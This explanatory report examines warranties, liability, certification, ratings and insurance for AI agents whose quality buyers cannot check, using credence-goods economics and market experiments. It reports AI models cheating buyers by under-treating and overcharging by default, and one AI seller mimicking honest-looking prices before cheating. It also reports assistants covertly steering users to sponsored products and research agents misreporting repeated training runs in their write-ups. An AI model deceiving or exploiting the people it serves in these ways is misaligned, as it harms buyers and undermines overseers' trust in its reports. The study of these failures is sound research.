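# Warranties, Liability, Certification, Ratings and Insurance for AI Agents Whose Quality Buyers Cannot Verify

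## What the buyer of an AI agent cannot check, and what might help

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a buyer by taking actions, such as making purchases, writing code or answering customers. The vendor, meaning the firm that sells or operates the agent, usually knows far more about the agent's quality than the buyer does. Other trades have the same problem and use warranties, legal liability, third-party certification, reputation systems and insurance to deal with it. Vendors, insurers and courts are now trying versions of these on AI agents. How well they work depends largely on what the buyer, or someone acting for the buyer, can find out about the agent's work.

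Suppose a food manufacturer buys an AI agent to choose its packaging suppliers. The agent collects quotes, negotiates, picks a supplier and places the order. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on markets with AI agents, lists purchasing between businesses among the markets where agents should gain ground early, because comparing suppliers takes so much effort. Before signing, the manufacturer can see the agent's price and speed, watch a demonstration, and read its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

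The manufacturer cannot see that the agent misreads a delivery clause once in several hundred orders. It also cannot see whether the agent favours suppliers that pay the vendor a commission, or whether the agent contacted all eleven suppliers named in its report. Much of this stays hidden after the purchase too. The boxes arrive and hold together, and the price looks reasonable, but nobody at the manufacturer knows whether another supplier would have charged 8% less, because it bought the agent to find that out.

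### Competence and loyalty

The agent in this example can fail in competence, by doing the job badly, or in loyalty, by doing it well for somebody else. Loyalty means acting in the buyer's interest even when another party would gain from a different choice. Professional law already separates the two, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026). A lawyer who misses a filing deadline may breach the duty of care, while one who conceals a conflict of interest may breach the duty of loyalty. Training and checklists help with care, but loyalty is harder to inspect because honest judgement and a hidden incentive can produce the same result.

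An agent can be disloyal without being bribed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers an agent that picks a seller because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent learned to value in training. A human agent who did this at the buyer's expense would fall short of the legal duty of loyalty. The paper also describes secret instructions from the company that deploys the agent, which may conflict with the user's request. The platform where an agent shops can have a similar effect. In the test marketplace of *CAVEAT* (2026), the platform lists its preferred products first by default, and a shopping agent has to re-sort the list to get past them. A manufacturer that discovers it overpaid for boxes would struggle to tell which of these things had happened, or whether the agent had just searched badly.

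### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before purchase, and an experience good, such as wine, by using it (both examples are from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observes that after the repair and the bill, the customer still worries that the mechanic may have charged for work never done or done work the car never needed.

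A purchasing agent has features of all three. The buyer can inspect its speed, and will learn within a few weeks of use whether it crashes or sends rude emails. Whether it chose the right supplier is a credence quality, which the buyer has to take on trust. Economists have modeled this last situation as a formal game, and have since run the game with AI sellers.

George Akerlof's 1970 argument about "lemons", the American word for bad used cars, concerns how hidden quality affects a market. Suppose, for example, that three kinds of purchasing agent are on sale in equal numbers and buyers cannot tell them apart.

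| Agent | Worth to the buyer per year | Cost to the vendor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Middling | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Poor | $20,000 | $10,000 |

A buyer who cannot tell the agents apart will pay at most their average worth, $60,000. At that price the vendor of a good agent loses $15,000 on every sale, and withdraws. Buyers who realise this expect the remaining agents to be worth $40,000 on average. That is less than the middling agent costs its vendor, who withdraws too. Only poor agents remain, selling for $20,000 or less. Each lost sale of a good agent would have left the buyer and vendor $25,000 better off in total. This is called adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the worse sellers or the riskier customers because the party making it cannot tell them from the better ones.

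The example doesn't fit software perfectly. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a vendor can copy an agent at negligible cost, though quality may also depend on how much computing power the vendor uses for each task. A vendor that has already built a good agent may therefore keep selling it at the average price, but it has little reason to pay for equally careful testing of the next version.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose when they cannot check an AI system's quality. Participants worked through ten rounds of each of three tasks, and in each round could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Without any quality information, participants delegated too little when lemons were scarce and too much when they were common. Showing an accuracy score for each system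 helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Even with full information, participants who could identify systems that were right 90% of the time handed them only about 58% of the decisions, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. Because the experimenters fixed the mix of systems, the study provides evidence about the buyer's side of Akerlof's argument but not about whether good vendors leave the market.

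So far this section has treated the agent's quality as fixed, and known to the vendor but not the buyer. A vendor can also hide how much effort it makes. After the contract starts, it might switch to a cheaper model, use less computing power per task, or skip the tests after an update. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the cost or cannot see the effort. An inspection before the sale can sort good agents from poor ones, but it does little to stop the vendor from cutting corners six months later. Paying by results can in principle address both problems, provided somebody notices the bad results.

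### How hard agents are to verify

Public documentation gives buyers little information for judging an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used general-purpose agents by the end of 2025. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. They published capability benchmarks for nine. Some tests may have been run but not disclosed, and a large customer can probably get more information under a confidentiality agreement, but a small one has to rely on what is public.

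Existing benchmarks mostly measure competence. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have built their tests around a user, some tools and a shared goal. That leaves out the counterparty against whom the agent has to defend its buyer's interests, such as the supplier a purchasing agent negotiates with.

Even on competence, a single correct answer is weak evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be correct across repeated tries and all the variants. The test used only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and it involved no tools or long tasks, so the figures do not give a failure rate for agents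 at work. But a sales demonstration is also a single try, and small error rates add up. An agent that handles each order correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get through twenty orders without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

An agent's polished report can hide a failure from anyone who reads only the report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a method for training AI models. The better result reached 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published. Both write-ups oversold how new the work was. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look better by luck. One agent described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better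 checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. The other left them out of its write-up. The reviewers caught this because they were specialists who read the transcripts. This was one very hard task, on which both agents were failing, so it is weak evidence of how often agents misreport routine work.

The evidence on loyalty is, if anything, more worrying. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favour airlines that paid a commission. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

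Buyers may not notice when an AI system steers them toward a sponsored product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot told to promote those titles, 61.2% did. The researchers then asked which products the system had promoted and scored each person by the share of their answers that were right, counting zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. The average was 17.9%, and it fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. A warning and a visible "Sponsored" label made no statistically significant difference to the choices. People presumably take more care over a packaging contract than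 over a free book, but the people in the study took part in the conversation, and a manufacturer that delegates the whole purchase does not. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches one travel site and not another. The user never sees that choice, which determines every option that follows.

An agent's tilt can also come from its underlying model. In the supply-chain bargaining experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the buying side's share of the gains from a deal ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% with Alibaba's Qwen models, depending on how capable the model was, and from 44.3% to 53.9% with Google's Gemini models. The provider was a better predictor of who came out ahead than the model's capability was. A manufacturer that bought the agent with the best benchmark scores could therefore end up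 with a poor negotiator.

### What buyers can check for themselves

Buyers can learn more from testing an agent on their own work than from a public benchmark. Epoch AI did this with its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models scored 65% on average, and that such a trial takes more work than most standard benchmarks. The results also apply only to the version tested.

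A buyer can use logs of the agent's actions to check whether it contacted eleven suppliers. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action records in 10 of the 30 agents they studied; another 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer hit a usage limit. Someone also has to read the logs, and even a complete record may not show why the agent preferred one supplier.

Spot checks are the most direct method, but they take a lot of time when failures are rare. If an agent makes a serious error in one order out of 200, the manufacturer has to check about 600 orders to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. At twenty minutes per order, that takes 200 hours, or five weeks of an employee's time, if the employee recognises the error on sight.

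Some precautions take almost no effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a short instruction to the user's request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models, and to zero in every OpenAI model tested. This helps only users who know to add the instruction. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents provided by a marketplace to steer users more than agents that users bring themselves. A manufacturer could therefore avoid any purchasing agent whose vendor also earns money from suppliers, if it can find out where the vendor's money comes from.

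After all this, the share of an agent's failures that the buyer notices and can prove is still well below 100%. Warranties, liability, certification, ratings and insurance differ in how much they depend on this share, called the detection rate.

### Five institutions

A warranty is a vendor's promise to pay the buyer or repair the agent if it fails in a stated way. The buyer pays for this promise as part of the price and gets money back only after a failure that both sides can recognise. A warranty against placing orders above an approved limit would therefore be workable, but one against choosing a poor supplier would not. If few failures are detected, a warranty costs good and bad vendors alike very little, so offering one is a weaker sign of quality.

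Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, whether or not the vendor has agreed to it. The vendor pays the injured party after a court judgment or a settlement, sometimes years later. The claimant must prove the harm and its cause and, under negligence rules, that the vendor was careless. Strict liability applies regardless of fault. Shahidi and colleagues describe the choice between negligence and strict liability for AI agents as unsettled.

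In certification, a third party inspects a product or vendor before the sale and states that it meets a written standard. This is useful only if the standard covers what buyers care about and the certifier gets enough access to test it. Usually the vendor chooses the certifier and pays the fee, an arrangement economists call issuer-pays, after the credit-rating agencies that collect fees from the issuers of the bonds they rate. This spares each buyer the cost of a separate inspection, but it gives the certifier a reason to be lenient, since a vendor that expects to fail can choose another certifier.

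A reputation system is a public or shared record of past performance, such as ratings, reviews or AI model leaderboards. Buyers typically supply the information after the job, without payment, and a good record brings the vendor more customers. The record can only contain what buyers noticed, which for a credence good may be little more than politeness and speed. It also becomes unreliable if a vendor with a bad record can start again under a new name.

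The vendor or the buyer pays an insurer a premium in advance, and the insurer pays out after a covered loss. To set the premium, the insurer needs a history of similar losses and a way to tell careful customers from careless ones. Otherwise the firms with the riskiest agents will be the most eager to buy insurance, and insured firms may stop checking their agents' work. An insurer can respond by inspecting its customers, which might improve quality, or by adding an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy.

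### Why software and professional services are the nearest comparisons

AI agents are too new to the market to have much of a record of claims, lawsuits or ratings, so most of the evidence has to come from older markets. One is software, where the buyer of a security program cannot judge its code and may not learn for months that it let an intruder in. Another is professional services, where a client hires a doctor or lawyer for judgement the client lacks, gives them room to use it, and has to worry about whose interests they serve. Someone who uses an AI agent to make purchases relies on it in much the same way.

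The comparison is weakest where agents change quickly. A surgeon's record over ten years helps predict how next week's operation will go, but an agent's record may describe a version that the vendor replaced last month. A certificate can go out of date in the same way.

A flaw in a popular agent reaches every customer at about the same time, whereas a careless accountant harms only their own clients. This is a problem for insurers, who count on most customers not having losses in the same year. Scale also weakens human supervision. ZwillGen imagines a single adviser nominally overseeing 10,000 AI-managed accounts, with almost no chance to exercise judgement over any one decision.

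Finally, vendors that look like competitors may be selling agents built on the same model. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A vendor may therefore be warranting behaviour that another company can change, and a single fault in a model could lead to claims against dozens of vendors. Staufer and colleagues note that this has some advantage for certifiers, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. They would still have to test each finished agent, because its tools and instructions also affect what it does.

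## Experiments on expert markets with human and AI sellers

In a real market, it is hard to isolate the effect of an institution such as liability, because prices, sellers and buyers all change at the same time. Economists have therefore built a small artificial market for credence goods, in which they can add one institution and hold everything else fixed. The first participants were students, and later experiments have used AI models.

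### The rules of the game

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter chose the numbers that later experiments reuse. There are four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer has a problem, which is equally likely to be big or small, and does not know which it is. A round goes as follows:

1. Each seller posts two prices between 1 and 11 points, one for a cheap treatment and one, at least as high, for an expensive treatment.
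2. Each buyer sees the prices and either goes to a seller or stays out. Staying out is worth 1.6 points.
3. The seller learns which problem the buyer has, at no cost and without error.
4. The seller provides one of the treatments. The cheap one costs the seller 2 points and solves only small problems. The expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds.
5. The seller charges one of the two posted prices, and the buyer has to pay. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing.

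Sellers can cheat in three ways. Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem. Over-treatment means giving the expensive treatment to a buyer with a small one. Overcharging means providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. The vendor of an AI agent could likewise run a small model on a task that needs a large one, run a large model where a small one would do, or run a small model and bill for a large one.

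The first two kinds of cheating waste points. Under-treatment destroys 10 points of value to save 4, and over-treatment spends 6 points where 2 would have been enough. Overcharging only moves points from the buyer to the seller. If all four buyers get the right treatment, the market produces 24 points a round, because each solved problem is worth 10 points and costs an average of 4 to treat. If all the buyers stay out, they get 6.4 points in total.

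### What self-interested players should do

The version in Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, is easiest to work through because a seller without customers earns nothing. We assume everyone cares only about their own points and knows that the others do too.

With no institution, a seller earns the most by always providing the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. Buyers expect this. They have a 50% chance of getting their problem solved, which is worth 5 points on average, so they enter only if the higher price leaves them at least 1.6 points. The highest whole-number price that does so is 3. Competition brings the price down to that level, where sellers earn 1 point per buyer and buyers earn 2 on average. Total income is 12 points, half of what the market could produce.

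Under verifiability, buyers can see which treatment they received, so the seller must charge the price for that treatment and cannot overcharge. Buyers still can't tell whether the treatment was the right one, but they can work out which treatment the seller would rather provide by comparing the markups (each price minus its cost).

| Prices (cheap, expensive) | Seller's markup (cheap, expensive) | What the seller provides | Buyer's average payoff |
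|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 1, −1 | Always the cheap treatment | 2 |
| 2, 7 | 0, 1 | Always the expensive treatment | 3 |
| 3, 7 | 1, 1 | Whichever the buyer needs | 5 |

A seller with equal markups gains nothing from providing the wrong treatment, so equal markups work as a promise of honesty. Buyers go to the sellers who make this promise, competition pushes prices down to 3 and 7, and total income reaches 24. This assumes that buyers know the seller's costs and that a seller who gains nothing by cheating will be honest.

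Under liability, the seller must solve the problem. The seller uses the cheap treatment for small problems and the expensive one for big problems, at an average cost of 4, but always charges the higher price, which competition brings down to 5. The seller earns 1, the buyer earns 5, and total income is again 24. Sellers still overcharge for small problems, but no money is wasted on the wrong treatment.

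In theory, then, verifiability and liability work equally well.

### What 936 students did

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 students play in groups of eight for 16 rounds. Sellers in this version also received 1.6 points for a round without trade. The researchers switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on and off. With competition, buyers could choose among all four sellers instead of facing one assigned at random. With reputation, buyers could recognise a seller they had used before, but they never saw how that seller had treated anyone else, as a public rating would have shown.

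In the table, under-treatment is the share of treated buyers with a big problem who got the cheap treatment. Overcharging is how often sellers charged the higher price when they gave the cheap treatment to a buyer with a small problem. Efficiency is the players' total gain over not trading, as a share of the maximum possible gain. A dash means the rules made that kind of cheating impossible.

| Rule | Competition | Reputation | Buyers who traded | Under-treatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
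|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| None | No | Yes | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| None | Yes | No | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| None | Yes | Yes | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | No | No | 50% | 60% | – | 16% |
| Verifiability | No | Yes | 60% | 38% | – | 30% |
| Verifiability | Yes | No | 88% | 53% | – | 34% |
| Verifiability | Yes | Yes | 93% | 36% | – | 46% |
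| Liability | No | No | 82% | – | 75% | 84% |
| Liability | No | Yes | 76% | – | 70% | 72% |
| Liability | Yes | No | 99% | – | 70% | 92% |
| Liability | Yes | Yes | 98% | – | 66% | 96% |
| Both | No | No | 82% | – | – | 81% |
| Both | No | Yes | 76% | – | – | 71% |
| Both | Yes | No | 98% | – | – | 88% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 99% | – | – | 93% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Efficiency was at least 71% in every market with liability and at most 46% in every market without it. Sellers under liability still overcharged around 70% of the time when they could, but buyers kept buying. They seem to have minded being overcharged much less than having their problem left unsolved. With both competition and liability, sellers cut prices so far that they averaged 1.2 to 1.3 points a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received for not trading. Real sellers in that position would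 presumably raise their prices or leave the market.

Verifiability did not improve markets without competition. The theory assumes that sellers post equal markups, but only about 4% of the price pairs in these markets had them. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which looks fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 4 points on a small problem and 2 on a big one. But the seller earns twice as much from the cheap treatment as from the expensive one. Even the few sellers who posted equal markups over-treated about 40% of the time.

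Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter describe the effect of verifiability as minor at best. That description fits markets without competition better than competitive ones, where verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34%, or from 14% to 46% if buyers could also recognise sellers. Sellers posted equal markups more often in competitive markets, in 23% of cases according to their 2009 working paper. Still, 46% is less than half the efficiency achieved with liability under the same conditions.

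The evidence on whether reputation protects buyers is discouraging. In the market with no rule and no competition, buyers traded more and sellers overcharged less when buyers could recognise sellers, but under-treatment did not fall. Sellers' average profit rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points, while buyers earned 0.75, less than half of what they would have earned by staying out.

The working paper suggests why reputation did not bring the large benefits found in earlier experiments. In those markets, buyers always noticed when a seller cheated them. Here, a seller who gives everyone the cheap treatment still satisfies the half of buyers who have a small problem. Buyers did react when they found out they had been under-treated. In the markets without liability or competition, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a seller had solved their problem, but only 32% did so after under-treatment.

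In the market with no rule, no competition and no reputation, 29% of the student sellers provided the cheap treatment in all 16 rounds, and 27% provided the right treatment in all 16. Some sellers were honest even when it cost them money, which helped keep this market going. These results don't show whether AI sellers would do the same.

### The same market with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for all eight players. In the first set of markets, the agents played a single round. The researchers gave the sellers either no objective (the default) or an instruction to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both. They ran 50 markets for each combination of these four conditions and three institutional settings, 600 in total. The table shows how many of the AI buyers entered the market.

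| Seller's objective | No institution | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Own payoff | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Total payoff | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each seller had to state in advance how it would treat and charge each of the four buyers, so the researchers could measure fraud even when no buyer entered the market. With no institution, the default sellers and those maximising their own payoff always chose to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The default result matters more because nobody had told those sellers to be selfish. Sellers told to care about fairness or total payoff were nearly always honest, though the fairness group sometimes over-treated.

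The fairness group's honesty did not help it when there was no institution. Its sellers posted average prices of 4 and 8, and buyers, who could see the prices but not the instruction, stayed away. The sellers maximising total payoff asked only 2 and 6, and filled the market without making any profit. Under verifiability they asked 2 and 3, losing 3 points on every big problem, which no real vendor could keep up. Liability brought in every buyer whatever the sellers' instruction, and the selfish and default sellers went on overcharging where they could.

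The researchers then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each for every condition, leaving out liability because it had already worked. The agents could see their own past prices, choices and payoffs. Participation mostly recovered, but the cheating continued. With self-interested sellers and no institution, almost no buyers entered at the opening prices, but sellers quickly cut their prices and almost all buyers were participating by round four. The next table compares the AI markets with the 2011 student markets, covering only markets with competition in which buyers could not recognise sellers.

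| Rule | Sellers | Buyers who traded | Under-treatment | Average price paid | Total income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Students | 73% | 73% | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| None | AI, no objective | 77% | 100% | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| None | AI, own payoff | 67% | 100% | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| None | AI, fairness | 100% | 2% | 4.4 | 22.2 |
| None | AI, total payoff | 100% | 6% | 3.4 | 21.7 |
| Verifiability | Students | 88% | 53% | 5.2 | 16.6 |
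| Verifiability | AI, no objective | 99% | 100% | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Verifiability | AI, own payoff | 89% | 97% | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Verifiability | AI, fairness | 94% | 0% | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| Verifiability | AI, total payoff | 100% | 3% | 4.3 | 23.5 |

The students' totals include the 1.6 points that their sellers received for not trading, which AI sellers did not get. These payments add about 1.7 points to the students' total with no institution and about 0.8 to their total with verifiability.

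Some students were honest and others were not. The AI sellers under-treated nearly everyone or nearly no one, depending on a sentence in the prompt, which affected them much more than verifiability or reputation did. With no institution in place, under-treatment by the default sellers fell from almost 100% to 87% when buyers could recognise them, but under-treatment by the self-interested sellers stayed at 100%.

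Erlei and Meub conclude that verifiability and reputation have unpredictable effects on income in AI markets, and sometimes reduce it. Their figures support this less well than it appears, because the mix of big and small problems seems to have differed between conditions. If sellers under-treat every big problem, and half of the problems are big, a round can produce at most 12 points on average. The self-interested sellers with no institution did under-treat every big problem, but the average was 15.2, so about 69% of the problems they treated must have been small. The same calculation gives about 40% for the default sellers under verifiability.

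So the mix of problems seems to have differed a lot between conditions. With an even mix, the published rates of trade and fraud would produce between 10 and 13 points in all eight conditions with default or self-interested sellers, including those where buyers could recognise sellers. The apparent harm from verifiability would disappear, and so would the reported drop in income when buyers could recognise self-interested sellers. But neither institution would look very useful, because the sellers kept cheating under both.

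### Why buying on price does not work

The AI buyers seem to have looked at how high the prices were and ignored what the two prices together implied. In the single-round markets with verifiability, self-interested sellers posted average prices of 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, a markup of 3 on either. In theory, equal markups signal honesty, and a buyer who believed the signal would expect 3 points, but no buyer entered. The default sellers posted 4 and 7, a markup of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, which gave them a reason to under-treat. A buyer who worked this out would expect 1 point and stay out, yet every buyer entered.

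Buyers who avoided sellers with equal markups were right to do so, because those sellers also cheated widely. The assumption that a seller is honest when cheating brings no gain did not hold for GPT-5.1.

Buyers who choose the cheapest seller do not punish cheating, because cheating lets a seller charge less. An honest seller spends 4 points per buyer on average, while a seller who gives everyone the cheaper treatment spends 2 and can undercut any honest competitor. In the markets with default sellers and no institution, each seller who had any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 in the students' markets, so competition was fierce but only over price.

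Experience over 16 rounds mostly did not correct this. With no institution in place, buyers kept returning to self-interested sellers whom they could recognise, paying 4.1 points on average for a 50% chance of getting 10. Their expected gain was 0.9 points, while staying out was worth 1.6.

Verifiability should have made the problem easier to spot. Over the 16 rounds, the default sellers that won customers charged on average about 2.7 for the cheap treatment and 5.5 for the expensive one. The expensive treatment cost the seller 6, so providing it at that average price would have lost half a point each time, and these sellers never provided it. The buyers knew the costs and could have seen this from the price list. A firm buying an AI agent would find this harder to see, because it rarely knows what a task costs the vendor in computing power. Erlei and Meub varied only the sellers' instructions,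 so their study doesn't show whether buyers told to compare markups would have chosen better.

### Showing buyers the AI's objective

If one sentence in a prompt determines whether an AI seller cheats, an obvious remedy is to show buyers that sentence. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this with human buyers in single-round markets with the same costs and payoffs, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the AI seller.

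Erlei first compared human sellers with an AI told to maximise its own payoff. With no institution, 66% of buyers went to a seller when the sellers were human, compared with 44% to 50% when they were AI, depending on what example data the AI had received. Markets with human sellers reached 61% of the maximum income, and those with AI sellers reached 37% to 38%. (This measure counts all income, so the figures are not comparable with the efficiency column for 2011.) The AI sellers still earned more than the human ones, at the buyers' expense, which gives sellers a reason to use AI. Under liability, 77% to 78% of buyers went to a seller, whether the sellers were human or AI.

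One result suggests how an AI seller could exploit a signal that looks honest. Under verifiability, the AI that had seen 300 examples from human markets copied human sellers by posting prices of 4 and 8, which gave it equal markups. Buyers trusted it as much as they did human sellers. It then under-treated them, even though this earned it nothing extra and Erlei had told it that its choices affected real people's pay.

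In the last experiment, human sellers could delegate their decisions to Claude, and most did. In half of the markets, they could also choose Claude's objective. A small majority of those who delegated there chose an objective that took the buyer into account, either total payoff or fairness. Erlei showed the chosen objective to some buyers and hid it from others.

With no institution, participation was 80% when buyers could see the AI's objective and 66% when they could not. Disclosure raised income from 52% to 74% of the maximum. Buyers moved away from selfish AI sellers, whose share fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing an AI that maximised total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Human sellers who had not delegated also lost customers, because buyers could not see their motives. Disclosure only requires showing buyers a line of text, yet Erlei puts its gain at roughly 20 percentage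 points of efficiency, against 35 for liability.

When every AI seller had the selfish objective, disclosing this to buyers reduced participation with no institution from 70% to 56% and raised the share of buyers choosing a human seller from 20% to 53%. With no institution, sellers earned the most when the AI was selfish and buyers could not see its objective, so sellers have good reason to hide a selfish objective.

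In these experiments, buyers could trust the disclosure because the experimenter made it. Sellers did not know that buyers might see their choice, so they had no reason to pick an objective to impress them. Neither condition would hold in a real market. Erlei expects that without regulation, all sellers would claim to care about their customers, whatever objective they had given the AI, and buyers would learn to ignore the claim.

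A true statement of the objective can also mislead. When Claude played against AI buyers under verifiability, the version told to care about fairness still planned to under-treat half of the buyers with big problems. Under liability, the version told to maximise total payoff overcharged 92% of the time, which its instruction allowed because overcharging leaves the total unchanged. If vendors had to disclose an agent's objective, somebody would therefore need to check that the vendor uses the stated prompt and test how the agent behaves under it. A prompt also doesn't reveal preferences that the underlying model picked up in training.

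### How far the results carry

The stakes were small. In the 2011 experiment, 4 points were worth one euro, so a student who under-treated a buyer gained one euro, and participants left with 14 euros on average. The AI agents in the AI-only markets were not paid. People's honesty also varied between experiments, so a comparison between humans and AI depends a good deal on which humans are studied. In Erlei's online study, only 15% to 20% of human sellers chose to overcharge, far fewer than among the students in the 2011 experiment.

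The results also depend on the model. Each AI study used only one, and both models are now old. The 2026 study partly repeats the 2025 study with a newer model, since both included single-round markets with only AI players. In both, the default sellers cheated when the rules allowed it, and every buyer entered under liability. Without liability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet buyers never entered, while GPT-5.1 buyers entered some markets when prices were low enough. Cheating by default sellers has therefore appeared in models from two companies, but how AI buyers respond to a lack of liability looks much less settled.

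The prompts may have encouraged the cheating. They told the agents to act as participants in an experiment, stay in character and find a strategy, and called everyone "Player A" or "Player B". An agent that knows it is advising a patient or buying for a manufacturer might behave better, or worse if its vendor's instructions favour profit. The fraud rates can't be used to estimate how often commercial agents cheat, but the experiments show that a capable model can cheat without being told to be selfish.

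The most important limit concerns liability, the institution that did best. Sellers in these games cannot break the liability rule, because the software removes the option of leaving a problem unsolved. Nobody has to notice the failure, prove it, hire a lawyer or wait for a court, and there is no risk of a court making a mistake.

Suppose the game is changed so that sellers can under-treat again, but a cheated buyer has some chance of proving it and recovering the full 10 points lost. Under-treatment saves the seller 4 points, so liability deters it only if the buyer's chance of proving it is above 40%. If buyers can prove only one case in ten, damages must exceed 40 points, four times the loss, to deter sellers. If the seller owes only a refund of the price, say 5 points, buyers must be able to prove more than 80% of cases.

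## Warranties on security software

In the experiments, the software forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem. A real vendor can accept a similar duty by offering a warranty. A warranty costs a vendor more if its product fails often, so buyers can learn something about quality from which vendors offer one. Vendors of security software have tried such warranties since 2014.

### How a warranty can signal quality

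In Michael Spence's 1977 model, many sellers compete, and those with better products offer larger warranties because they expect to pay out less often. This works only if buyers know how warranties relate to quality in that market. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that a warranty can work even when a single seller offers a new product that buyers have never used. A full warranty covers the whole difference in value between a working product and a broken one, so buyers don't need to know how often the product breaks. If the seller offers only a partial warranty, buyers should suspect that it expects to gain at their expense. They refuse, so the seller does best by offering a full warranty.

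This argument only works if there is an event that both sides can observe afterwards. A car's build quality is hard to describe in a contract, but a breakdown is easy to verify. Similarly, a lawyer who cannot prove their skill to a new client can charge $10,000 for winning the case and $1,000 for losing it.

Suppose a failed task costs the buyer $100. A good agent fails on 2% of tasks and costs its vendor $5 per task to run. A bad agent fails on 10% and costs $3. Both vendors promise to pay the buyer $100 for every failure that the buyer notices and can prove. If *d* is the share of failures that the buyer notices and can prove, each task costs the good vendor an average of 5 + 2*d* dollars and the bad vendor 3 + 10*d*.

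| Detection rate | Good vendor's cost per task | Bad vendor's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 10% | $5.20 | $4.00 |
| 25% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 50% | $6.00 | $8.00 |
| 100% | $7.00 | $13.00 |

The good vendor is cheaper only if buyers can prove more than 25% of failures. Below that, the bad vendor can offer the same warranty at a lower price, although its agent is much worse value once we count the buyer's losses. In general, the detection rate has to exceed

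(difference in cost per task) ÷ (loss per failure × difference in failure rates)

which here is 2 ÷ (100 × 0.08), or 0.25.

If the vendor promises less than the full loss, the payout replaces the loss in this formula. With a payout of $40, buyers would have to prove 62.5% of failures. With a payout below $25, the good vendor is never cheaper, even if buyers prove every failure, so a refund of an $8 fee would be far too small to separate the two vendors.

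The formula also assumes that buyers detect the same share of both agents' failures. If the good vendor reports all its failures, its cost is $7 per task. A bad vendor that hides its failures can undercut the good one if buyers prove fewer than 40% of them. Keeping honest logs then puts a vendor at a competitive disadvantage, unless buyers value the logs for their own sake.

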